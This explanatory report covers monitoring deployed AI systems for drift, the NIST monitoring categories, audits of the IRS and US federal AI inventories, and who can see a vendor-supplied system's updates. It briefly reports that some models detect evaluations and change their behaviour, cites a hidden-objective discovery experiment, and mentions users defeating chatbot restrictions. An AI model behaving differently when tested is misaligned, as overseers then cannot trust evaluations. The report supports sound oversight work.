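# Monitoring AI systems for changes in behaviour and operating conditions

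## What can change once an AI system is in use?

AI monitoring means measuring an AI system in use to find out whether it still works as it did when it was approved. Bank programs that score loan applicants, hospital programs that warn of deteriorating patients and retail chatbots that answer customers will all have passed some kind of test before release. That test measures performance on one set of cases at one time, but the system and the world around it keep changing afterwards. Engineers call many of these changes drift, which means a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers.

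### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. For the bank, it might be a file of numbers, learned from past loans, that is used to calculate an applicant's probability of default from their details. An AI system is one or more models together with the data feeds, software, instructions and people that put them to use.

Official documents often blur the distinction between AI models and AI systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, and 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system adds further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Similarly, under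 *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system. By that reasoning, the European Commission says that an AI agent, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, will typically be a system too.

A wider definition of the system suits monitoring better. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) includes the people and procedures that operate the system and act on its outputs, and notes that the learned component is commonly only a small part of it. In Sun and colleagues' example of a recommendation service, the model estimates which items a user will like, while the system around it collects live data and applies business rules such as paid promotions. If the company rewrites its promotion rules, customers see different recommendations even though the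 model is the same, and checking only the model won't detect the change.

The boundary can also determine who is to blame. In the AlienChat dispute in China, which Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the application had elicited the output.

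### Testing before release, monitoring afterwards

Most AI evaluation effort still goes into testing before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, gives several reasons why such testing cannot be enough. Developers mostly run these tests in controlled settings. Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so a test captures only a sample of their behaviour. Real users also interact with a system in far more ways than a test can cover.

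The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts, similarly finds that evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to the summary in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A good test result from such a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use than the same result from a simple loan-scoring formula.

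Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly as any measurement, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering, made once a system is at least partly in operation. It need not be continuous, so both a single field study and an automatic check every minute count. They limit the term to measurements of the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes wider indicators such as economic trends or the spread of AI models.

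### The kinds of change

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a system's configuration as six items: the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions of the features that the code computes from that data, the model's weights, the prompts and their orchestration, and the execution environment. (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle.) A change to any of these items can change the system's answers. Even when none of them has changed, the system's results can fall outside the range its operators accept because the world its cases come from has changed.

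A little notation helps with changes in the world. Let x stand for an input, such as an applicant's details, and y for the correct answer, here whether the applicant repays. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of case arrives. P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given a particular input. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, uses these two quantities to define the main terms:

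- Input shift, also called data drift or covariate shift, is a change in P(x). The bank starts to receive more applications from young people.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) changes as well. Applicants with the same details as before now default more often.

Input shift and concept shift often occur together in practice. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of input shift, and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of concept shift. But rising wages can involve both. If everyone's pay rises, the incomes in loan applications go up, which changes P(x), but a given salary may also now indicate a relatively poorer borrower, which changes P(y|x). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) reserves the term "pure covariate drift" for cases in which P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays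 the same.

Usage varies a good deal, and a stranger to the field can easily go wrong here. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) traces attempts to settle the vocabulary back to 2012 and reports that new terms have appeared since. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, so that a change in the inputs alone would qualify. A vendor's promise to detect concept drift may thus mean little more than a comparison of inputs. When Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring, using the narrow definition, they found only two that monitored concept drift. Input shift was among the properties that the sources monitored most often. (Some of the other sources do measure accuracy directly, which would catch the damage from concept drift without naming the cause.)

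People cause the remaining changes. A provider, the organisation that develops or hosts a model and supplies it to others, may retrain the model or replace it with a new version. Someone may edit the harness, the software and settings around a language model, including its standing instructions, memory and tools. A change of hardware can also matter, because different chips may round the same arithmetic slightly differently.

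Alenezi's list of six does not include users or purpose, so they are easy to overlook. One participant in NIST's workshops observed that the stakes depend on whether a system's users are, for example, children or doctors. Another wanted to know how to document how people change their behaviour as they use these systems. A new group of users usually brings new inputs, but even the same question may call for a different answer when it comes from a frightened patient rather than a doctor.

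A change of purpose alters what counts as acceptable. Alenezi defines the acceptable range by an evaluation dataset, a set of quality measures and a threshold for each measure. Suppose the bank starts using its default score to decide which existing customers to phone about late payments. The cases and the correct answers are different, and a mistaken phone call is much less serious than a mistaken refusal. The old test results are almost no guide to how well the score will do the new job, even though no file on the server has changed.

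### A worked example

Suppose the bank's model is 95% accurate on easy cases, say applicants with long credit records, and 70% accurate on hard ones, say applicants with short records. When the bank tested the model, 20% of cases were hard, so its overall accuracy was the weighted average, 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%.

| Situation | Share of hard cases | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Overall accuracy |
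|---|---|---|---|---|
| At testing | 20% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| More hard cases arrive | 50% | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy on easy cases falls | 20% | 85% | 70% | 82% |
| Fewer hard cases arrive | 10% | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |

If hard cases rise to half of the total, accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though the model is unchanged and its accuracy on each kind of applicant is the same as before. A monitor that compares the current mix of applicants with the mix at testing will detect this shift without data on who eventually repaid.

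If the mix stays fixed but accuracy on easy cases falls to 85%, overall accuracy drops to 82%, slightly lower than when the mix changed. The input monitor detects no change, because the same kinds of people are applying in the same proportions. Concept drift or a faulty new version of the model could cause this drop, and the arithmetic would be the same. To notice it, the bank needs to compare predictions with real outcomes, known as ground truth, but loans take months or years to go bad.

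In the last row, the share of hard cases halves instead, and the input monitor raises an alarm even though the service has improved. A change in inputs is therefore a reason to investigate, but the bank can infer little about harm from the size of the change unless it also knows how accurate the model is on the cases that have become more common. The table also assumes that the new hard cases resemble the old ones. A real shift may bring in applicants of a kind the model has never encountered, and its accuracy on them could be below 70%.

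### Why a working service can give worse answers

Operators of ordinary software monitor its speed, availability, error rate and use of computing resources. Naveed and colleagues explain that these measures miss much of what can go wrong with a learned model, because a wrong prediction is still a technically valid response. For example, another department might start sending the bank's model monthly incomes instead of yearly ones. Each application would still contain a positive number in the right field, and the server would return a well-formed score at its usual speed without logging an error. But the model would score applicants as if they earned a twelfth of their actual income.

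The fault in that example occurred in data preparation, before the input reached the model. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the path from a prepared input to the model's output, the multi-step workflow of an agent (where there is one), the computing infrastructure, and the application or business process that uses the result. A fault can start in one layer and appear in another. An agent may take an unsafe action on the way to a correct answer, and someone who reads only the answer won't see it. A recommendation model may keep its measured accuracy while its users become less satisfied. None of the 94 sources in the review monitored all five layers, and only eight covered four.

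### The monitoring cycle

Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring techniques into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The bank can serve as the example again.

1. Define. The team decides what to measure, which rules the data must satisfy, and what to compare it with. This comparison point is the baseline: a reference period, dataset or set of results, here the 20% share of hard cases at testing. The team also sets a threshold, perhaps an alert if the share passes 30%.
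2. Observe. Software records the applications, the scores and, when they become known, the outcomes.
3. Detect. A program compares the new records with the baseline, using a statistical test, a measure of distance between distributions or a simple limit.
4. Notify. The program sends an alert, or puts the result on a dashboard or in a report.
5. Analyse. People read the logs and look at subgroups of cases to find the cause. They may learn that an advertising campaign has drawn in students.
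6. Respond. Somebody changes the system, for example by repairing a data feed, retraining the model or returning to an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. An alert by itself does not count as a response.

Software does most of the observing, detecting and notifying. People still do much of the defining, analysing and responding, according to the review, and what they define limits every later stage. If the bank's team defines a baseline only for the mix of applicants, the later stages will miss the fall from 95% to 85% on easy cases, however good the statistics are. The threshold matters too. A threshold of 30% would alert the bank to a moderate rise in hard cases, while one of 60% would miss the whole fall to 82.5%.

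### How NIST divided up the field

Much of the general discussion of monitoring now refers to NIST AI 800-4. To produce it, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers. Its staff drafted a set of monitoring categories from them, had three language models propose categories from the papers' abstracts, and then revised the two sets together. In April and May 2025 the center held three online workshops: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations. (Rao and colleagues give a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.) Participants in the largest workshop criticised the draft categories. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the collection of papers grew to 87, with a cut-off in June 2025.

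The report is a well-organised record of what practitioners found difficult in mid-2025. NIST's announcement of 9 March 2026, *New Report*, similarly describes the report's main contribution as documenting challenges and reporting experts' views. The report does not measure how well any monitoring method works. The organisers made no recordings, so the quotations from participants are near-verbatim notes.

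The six categories are below, with an invented example for each.

| Category | What people measure | A change it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system's functions still work as intended | Accuracy falls after a change in loan policy |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Responses slow down after a move to new servers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Staff stop questioning the scores they receive |
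| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Users find a wording that defeats a chatbot's restrictions |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | A new rule forbids one of the model's inputs |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide effects, such as on human flourishing | Wrong refusals pile up in one part of the population |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The last category also seems slightly inconsistent with their decision to leave out societal indicators, since it is hard to see how anyone would measure an effect on human flourishing by observing the system alone. A larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature concerned human factors, and a smaller share concerned security.

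Drift belongs mainly under functionality, where the NIST paper lists drift detection and the shortage of good ground truth among the barriers. Monitoring in any of the six categories presupposes that an organisation knows which systems it has. One workshop participant named "not knowing who's using what systems where" as a separate problem, and included AI services that employees use on personal devices.

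## How does an organisation find out which AI systems it is running?

If nobody responsible knows that a system exists, nobody chooses a baseline for it, connects its inputs and outputs to a monitor, or has the job of responding to its alarms. Organisations therefore keep an inventory of the AI systems they run, recording what each is for and who owns it.

Suppose the bank's complaints department starts using a hosted language model to decide which letters to answer first, without telling anyone. The provider then replaces the model with one that ranks reports of fraud below complaints about queues. The monitoring team may have excellent statistics on the loan model, but it will probably not learn that the complaints system exists until a customer complains about it.

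### What the US tax agency left off its list

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has kept an AI inventory since 2022. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventory for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Auditors compared the inventory with IRS policy and federal rules, checked its dates and required fields for errors, and interviewed the officials responsible for tools that seemed to be missing.

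The IRS counts AI use cases, meaning applications of AI to a particular business need. A single use case may contain several models. The agency listed 10 use cases in August 2022 and 126 active ones in June 2025. "Active" covers every stage before retirement, so the 126 include 77 still in development and 49 in operation.

Much of that growth was real, since 84 of the 126 use cases began in the three years to June 2025, but part of it came from the agency finding out what it already had. Forty-three use cases began before August 2022 but entered the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. Another 27 were added several months after they began, and 11 took one to two years or longer. For example, the IRS began work in November 2022 on a system that looks for possible insider threats among its computer users, but the system did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

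Officials attributed some of the delay to changing rules about which technologies to include, and to the time it took to tell everyone about them. In 2023, federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model, however simple. The requirement was dropped in 2024. The delays also look slightly worse than they were, because the IRS considers a use case to begin when managers approve resources for it. A system with a late entry was therefore not necessarily running unwatched all that time.

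In June 2025, some tools were missing from the inventory altogether. The Criminal Investigation unit had several AI tools, supplied under contract, that gather online information to help build criminal cases, and none was listed. The inventory also omitted the AI of ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities online, partly by using facial recognition to compare a person's picture with the photograph on an official document.

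ID.me's website mentioned its use of AI. But according to GAO's June 2025 audit, *Taxpayer Identity Verification*, the official who worked with the company on identity checks did not know that the agency's AI oversight rules applied to ID.me. The 2026 audit instead reports that officials did not know ID.me was using AI in its services. Clearer rules would have helped an official who misunderstood them, but if nobody knew about the AI, someone needed to ask ID.me whether it used any.

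The ID.me case also shows that an unlisted system can still be monitored. The IRS met with the company every two weeks and received weekly performance reports through a dashboard, which showed how many people passed the identity check and where others failed or gave up. But the agency could not show the auditors any measurable goals of its own to compare those figures with, and it relied on ID.me's assessment of its own performance. One headline measure, the "true pass rate", left out people who abandoned the process, so a fault that made more honest taxpayers give up would not necessarily have lowered it.

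### Ways of finding systems

An organisation can ask its staff, search its contracts, examine network traffic or sign-in records, scan its computers, or ask its vendors. Each method has large gaps, and the gaps differ. The table shows how these methods might work on five unrecorded systems at the bank.

| Unrecorded system | Methods likely to find it | Why other methods may miss it |
|---|---|---|
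| An analyst's script sends letters to a hosted model | Network traffic, software scan | The script has its own access key, and the analyst may have paid by card |
| Staff use a web chatbot with their work accounts | Sign-in records, network traffic | There is nothing to install and perhaps nothing to buy |
| Meeting software gains an AI summary feature | Vendor disclosure | The contract, the program and its network address are the same as before |
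| A contractor checks identities by facial recognition | Vendor disclosure, perhaps a contract search | The AI runs on the contractor's computers |
| An employee drafts letters with a chatbot on a personal phone | Staff declaration | The bank's accounts, computers and network play no part |

Asking staff which AI systems they use takes little effort, and staff can explain what a system is for, which logs don't show. The IRS sent agency-wide requests for this information in October 2024 and August 2025. Its policy said that all AI belonged in the internal inventory, but neither the requests nor the agency's presentations mentioned contracted or law-enforcement tools. Officials responsible for entries missing from the inventory told GAO that they knew about the governance process but not that it covered their contracted AI.

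Criminal Investigation officials also said they might have left some tools out of the inventory because listing them would reveal too much to people outside law enforcement. The concern is reasonable, and the auditors suggested putting a brief, general entry in the main inventory and the details in a separate, restricted one.

**Contract searches.** About 80% of the IRS's AI use cases involved contracting to some degree, so contracts are an obvious place to look. As of May 2025, the procurement office had not tried to review existing contracts, and thousands of documents remained unexamined. Procurement officials said a search for "AI" may fail because contracts describe the result the agency wants and often don't name the technology. But an official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible.

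The searches had used terms from federal guidance, and procurement staff had not asked the AI governance team for better ones. Terms that describe what a product does, such as "biometric", "transcription" or "risk score", might find more. The IRS had also bought contract-management software with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts, and had listed it in the inventory, but had no plans to use it to look for AI. Even a perfect search of contracts would miss free tools and AI that a vendor added after signing.

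An organisation can find some of the AI systems it is running by examining its network traffic. A program that uses a hosted model sends requests to the model's network address, called an endpoint. Firewalls and similar equipment can log the destination of each connection, and an administrator can compare those logs with a list of addresses that belong to AI services. Encryption usually hides the content of a request but often leaves its destination visible. A match shows that a computer contacted an AI service, but not whether a person was drafting a letter or a program was ranking loan applicants. Models that run on the organisation's own computers may produce no outside traffic.

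Many organisations let staff sign in to many outside services with one work account. The sign-in system then records who opened which service and, in some cases, which permissions they granted, such as access to a mailbox. It does not record the use of private accounts, or scripts that connect with an API key, a secret string that a provider issues so that programs can use its service.

**Software scans.** A scanning program can search the organisation's computers and stored code for installed applications, browser extensions, model files, API keys and code libraries for calling models. It cannot search a contractor's servers, and it may find a program without showing whether anyone has turned on its AI feature. According to the National Law Review, a preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) urges organisations to list API keys, agents, datasets and the permissions of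 embedded AI, as well as models. Listing keys is useful because each one can usually be traced to an account and the person who pays for it.

**Vendor disclosure.** Often only the vendor knows what AI a service contains. Federal rules that took effect in late 2025 direct agencies to require vendors, "when appropriate", to disclose their use of AI. IRS procurement officials expected this to narrow the gap in what the agency knew, but in December 2025 the IRS was still waiting for its parent department, the Treasury, to explain how to carry out the rules. A disclosure that is accurate at signing may also be out of date a year later, and the customer may not find out unless the contract requires the vendor to report changes.

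Shadow AI is AI used inside an organisation without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for overseeing it. The employee with the personal phone is the clearest case. Of the methods above, only a declaration is likely to uncover such use, so an organisation that punishes people for declaring it will probably learn less. Shadow AI can also occur without anyone breaking a rule. The ID.me system was an official service under an official contract, but auditors later reported that the officials dealing with it did not know it contained AI.

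Audits like the one at the IRS confirm that some systems are unlisted but don't show how many others exist, because the auditors looked for possible omissions and did not search every office. A survey of employees could estimate the rate of unapproved use if it asked both whether they used AI and whether their employer had approved the tool. Even then, employees have a reason to under-report unapproved use, and some use AI features without realising it.

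### AI inside software already bought

The AI feature in the table's meeting software is particularly hard to find. The bank approved the product years ago, and an update later added automatic summaries. No one signed a new contract, created a new account or installed a new program, so most searches find only a product the bank already knows about. The best check is probably for someone to go through the major products one at a time, reading the vendor's notes on each update and looking at the administrator's settings to see which AI features are on.

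The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for federal inventories, requires agencies to include AI embedded in other systems, whether they developed or bought it. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it impracticable to report every instance in commercial software individually. Agencies may instead report 20 common uses collectively, including transcribing meetings, sorting incoming email, drafting documents and generating code, with one line for each use even if it is found in many offices.

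At a small agency, these features can be the whole inventory. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports no AI that needed an individual entry. It lists uses of commercial products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Teams, each with an estimated 1 to 100 users.

A one-line inventory entry is enough to tell the public that an agency uses AI to sort email. It would not help much if an update began to rank messages from the public lowest, because it doesn't record which offices rely on the sorting or what normal sorting looks like. OMB's rules partly address this by requiring an individual entry for any "high-impact" use, meaning one whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A private company could adopt a similar rule, with one line for each ordinary product and a full record once a feature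 starts to influence what happens to a customer.

### What a record needs before monitoring can start

Banks have kept inventories of their models for years, and their regulators' definitions are a good place to start. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, defines a model inventory as an institution's system of record for key information about its models. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, according to OSFI's accompanying letter. *Model governance and model inventory management under E-23* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Crisil, lists the minimum contents as an identifier, name, description of features and use, risk rating, owner, developer and origin. The inventory covers models whose inherent risk is more than negligible, so a bank has to find and rate a model before it can justify leaving it out.

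A bank could use those fields to find the right person to call, but it would need more information to run a monitor. The table below lists what monitoring requires and compares it with the fields that US agencies had to consider for 2025.

| Field | Why monitoring needs it | In OMB's 2025 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | Results from different years stay together if the name changes | Yes |
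| Purpose | It determines which mistakes matter | Yes |
| Owner | Somebody with authority to act must receive the alarm | A contact email address only |
| Status and start date | Staff can separate running systems from planned, paused and retired ones | Yes |
| Provider, model version and harness | A change in any of them is a reason to test again | The vendor's name only |
| Inputs, outputs and location of logs | The monitor has to read them | A description of outputs and of data for training or evaluation |
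| Baseline | Present behaviour needs a point of comparison | No |
| Measures, thresholds and source of ground truth | They determine when an alert goes out | No |
| Dates of last change and last check | They reveal a stale record | No |

An agency could therefore complete the whole federal form correctly and still be unable to start monitoring a system. The form exists mainly for public reporting and oversight. For deployed high-impact uses, it includes a question about whether a process for ongoing monitoring exists, but not about what the process measures. The IRS collects more information internally, requiring staff to document the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and the data it uses before a system goes into operation.

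Required fields are sometimes left blank, however. GAO found that 62 entries in the IRS's June 2025 inventory each had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, though some of these gaps may be due to the federal form at the time, which had a single field for purpose and benefits. Nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development, and at least 10% did not name every business unit involved. A missing benefit is a minor fault for monitoring, but a missing status is serious because the record then does not show whether the system is running.

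In autumn 2024 the IRS was using the deployment dates in its inventory to schedule reviews before a federal deadline, but some of the dates were wrong. The agency corrected them after auditors pointed this out, and met the requirements.

The IRS introduced reviews of each entry in 2024, then suspended them in early 2025 after staff cuts. Its AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its people, including contractors. A proper review could be slow because the reviewer had to talk to the owner until they understood the system. By May 2025 the team was accepting entries that contained only a name, a business unit and points of contact, because it considered a partial entry better than none.

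That seems right as an emergency measure. With a name and a contact, somebody can at least ask further questions, while a busy official faced with thirty compulsory fields may not declare the system at all. But a partial entry needs a deadline for completion, and the people who could complete it were leaving. Officials said that sudden departures made it harder for the remaining staff to know whether a project was active, paused or cancelled. The cuts also affected checks on the systems themselves. One official said in May 2025 that their team could not validate a new use case because it had too few staff to collect the necessary audit results.

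The IRS agreed to all eight of the auditors' recommendations, which include a full quality-assurance process and a search for existing contracts that involve AI. A new policy in February 2026 explained how to treat third-party and sensitive systems and restored independent expert review for high-impact uses.

### Why one entry per model is too few

The IRS first used one system to help choose tax returns for research audits. Two other business units now use it to identify returns that appear at risk of breaking the rules and select them for audit. All three uses shared one inventory entry, and GAO thought each should have its own.

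The IRS disagreed, saying that all the uses had a similar goal. It gave a similar answer about an entry that combined two tools for programmers, one that translates old code into a modern language and another that answers questions about code. The project team confirmed that the tools operated independently, but officials replied that programmers used both in the same scenario and that the agency's definition of a use case allows several models.

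The IRS's position has some merit. Every additional entry makes more work for a depleted team, and OMB itself tells agencies to streamline approvals where closely related uses have similar risks. An inventory that split every system as finely as possible would soon become unreadable and probably out of date.

For monitoring, though, the auditors' case for separate entries is stronger. The units deal with different groups of taxpayers, so their normal mix of inputs is likely to differ. What counts as a good result may differ too, since a research programme may want returns that help it learn about taxpayers in general, while an enforcement unit wants returns that contain errors. On risk, the auditors added that a separate entry would show when the system went into operation in each new setting and whether that use counted as high-impact.

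A shared record can hide a failure in one of the units that use a model. Suppose one unit audits 10,000 of the returns that a model selects and another audits 1,000, and that at first 80% of the audits in each unit find a real error. If the smaller unit's rate then falls to 50%, the combined rate is still (8,000 + 500) / 11,000, or about 77%. A monitor with a single baseline would show a drop of under three percentage points, which a manager might dismiss as noise.

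A sensible compromise would be a parent entry for the shared model, with a short record under it for each use. Staff could then find every unit that depends on the model when it changes, and could detect a decline in one unit's results by comparing them with that unit's own baseline. The same cross-references would help when outside conditions change. For example, two other IRS use cases, in different business units, analyse the same tax form, so a redesign of that form could disrupt both.

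### The US federal inventory

Most US civilian agencies must compile an inventory of their AI use cases every year, and OMB combines the versions that they can make public. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 use cases, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, but not all of them are running systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had already retired roughly 9% of the full list.

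Reports differ on how fast the list grew because they use different totals for 2024. GovExec gives an increase of 105% over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%. The first consolidated list for 2024 had 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies, FedScoop reported at the time. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* dates that list to 16 December 2024. Several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had grown to 2,133 use cases from 41 agencies. The later total is the better baseline because it includes the agencies that filed late.

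| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first 2024 list | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| With the updated 2024 list | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| With the updated list, leaving out NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |

The table's last row leaves out the space agency NASA because its count rose from 18 to 425 with little change in what it was doing. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development uses it had not reported before. NASA's earlier counts changed for similar reasons. It had one of the two highest counts in fiscal year 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that when NASA's total fell in 2024, officials attributed the drop to a clarified definition of research and development. The Department of Energy gave the same explanation for its own drop that year,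 and its count then rose from 79 to 340 in 2025. Excluding both agencies, the government-wide increase is about 40%, though some of Energy's rise may reflect new systems.

Some of the growth was real. At 11 agencies that auditors examined for the 2025 report, use cases involving generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. But the year-on-year change in the total is a poor measure of how much more AI the government is using. Even the number of agencies that submitted is uncertain. GovExec counts 56 and Brookings 41, perhaps because some of the 56 reported having no AI to list.

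Other agencies have had data quality problems like those at the IRS. The 2023 audit found that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had listed things they later decided were not AI. In the 2025 edition, some agencies still had not kept permanent identifiers for their use cases, so Brookings had to match entries across years by agency and name. It managed to match a little over 1,000. Under this method, a renamed system appears as one retired system and one new one.

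The public list also omits much of what agencies have recorded internally. Sixty-one of the IRS's 126 active use cases were neither sensitive nor exempt research, so the agency could have published them, but only 25 appeared individually in the Treasury's January 2026 inventory. Officials told GAO that the owners of some use cases, or the Treasury, had asked to withhold them.

Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 use cases high-impact, about 12%. OMB asks about ongoing monitoring only for high-impact uses in full deployment, so the inventory doesn't show whether most of the government's AI is monitored. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information about managing risk. Some of those agencies may have good monitors that they failed to report, but the inventory doesn't show which ones do.

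## Who owns a system, and who can see enough of it to monitor it?

With a good inventory, a monitoring team knows whom to contact about a system, but that person may not be able to see much of what the system is doing, especially if another company built it.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes an imaginary program that a hospital uses for suspected strokes. The program reads brain scans and details such as the patient's age and the time since symptoms began, then recommends treating the patient on the spot, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring and re-evaluating them. Suppose the hospital bought the program from a company. The table shows four roles that organisations often confuse.

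| Role | In the stroke example | Usually sees | Seldom sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, who answers for the results and can change or stop the system | Head of the stroke service | Patients' outcomes, complaints, how staff use the advice | The model's internals and some of its updates |
| Operating team, which keeps the software running | Hospital IT department | Response times, errors, failed connections | Whether a recommendation was medically right |
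| Provider, which develops and updates the model | The company that sold the program | Training data, test results, every version | What happened to the patients |
| Independent reviewer, who checks the others' work | A safety committee or outside auditor | Whatever the contract, the law or the owner allows | Anything the others decline to hand over |

The operating team does not own the system, though people easily mistake it for the owner because its staff receive the automatic alerts. They can restart a server at night, but they have no authority to tell doctors to ignore the program's advice on patients over 75.

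The word "accountable" adds to the confusion. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight of clinical AI. These can fall on different people or organisations after a single mistake. A court might hold the company liable for a faulty model while a medical board questions the doctor who followed the model's advice. Neither process would necessarily establish who should have checked the error rate every month.

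Independence is of limited use to a reviewer without access. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Noticing a fall in accuracy is easier, though, and a reviewer may need only the recommendations and the outcomes to do it.

### What the provider and the hospital cannot see

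If the program recommends a transfer and doctors at the specialist centre find that the patient did not have a stroke, the finding goes into the centre's records. The first hospital may not learn of it until weeks later, and the provider may never learn of it, although the provider needs such cases to calculate how often its program recommends unnecessary transfers.

According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, developers of general-purpose models also don't know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them monitor that use and pass the information on. Sharing logs would help, but logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to share their data. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and avoid legal trouble over their training data.

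Some of the reasons for withholding data from a software company are good. A stroke patient, for example, has not agreed to let the company's engineers read their medical notes. A hospital could often send monthly counts instead, such as the number of recommended transfers and confirmed strokes in each age group, although very small counts might still identify someone.

A provider may also depend on another company's system. If the stroke program used another company's language model to summarise patients' notes, the hospital's provider might not know that the model had changed. One participant in NIST's workshops said of outside applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Another said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and make sure the organisation could monitor each new feature before turning it on.

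AI use through personal accounts is even harder to monitor. If a doctor asks a chatbot about a patient through a personal account instead of using an approved AI tool, the chatbot's provider has the conversation but may not know that it concerns the hospital. The hospital has no record of it, so nobody can compare the chatbot's answer with what happened to the patient.

### Update notices and pinned versions

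A provider may announce an update in release notes, in an email to a registered contact or on an administrator's dashboard, but some changes go unannounced. Providers of hosted models commonly offer two kinds of model name. A general name points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, so the same request may reach a different model tomorrow. A dated name points to one version until the provider retires it. Engineers call using a dated name "pinning".

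Pinning a model version is supposed to keep its trained parameters the same. The customer's own instructions, documents and tools can still change, and so can the conditions in which the system is used. Pinning may not cover the provider's safety filters, serving software or hardware either, although the customer can test for some of these changes from outside. A pinned model also keeps its known faults, and when the provider retires it, the customer has to move on the provider's timetable. The main benefit is probably time, because the customer can run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

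The rules around a model can change too. Suppose the stroke model gives a patient a score of 0.62, and the program recommends a transfer for scores above 0.65. If the provider lowered that threshold to 0.60, the program would recommend a transfer for the same score. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore consider any change that can alter a system's outputs or what those outputs mean to users, not just new model versions. This includes changes to data preparation, thresholds, other software and the screen that shows the advice.

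An update notice that mentions only "performance improvements" gives users little information. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest telling users how performance has changed for particular groups, whether some recommendations have become more frequent, where the provider has now validated the system, and why it made the update.

### The argument of *Update Opacity*

Hatherley coined "update opacity" for cases in which expert users cannot tell why a model now gives a different output from its previous version for the same input. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, it may be enough for a doctor to know that a program now recommends transfers more often for older patients. They don't think the doctor needs a full causal explanation.

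The argument starts with doctors, who learn through repeated use when a system's advice is reliable. An update can make that knowledge wrong without their noticing. The information they need may not exist, may be inaccessible, or may come in a form they can't use during an emergency. Announcing every update would bury the important ones, and stopping all updates would leave the system outdated as conditions change, so someone has to decide which updates to tell users about.

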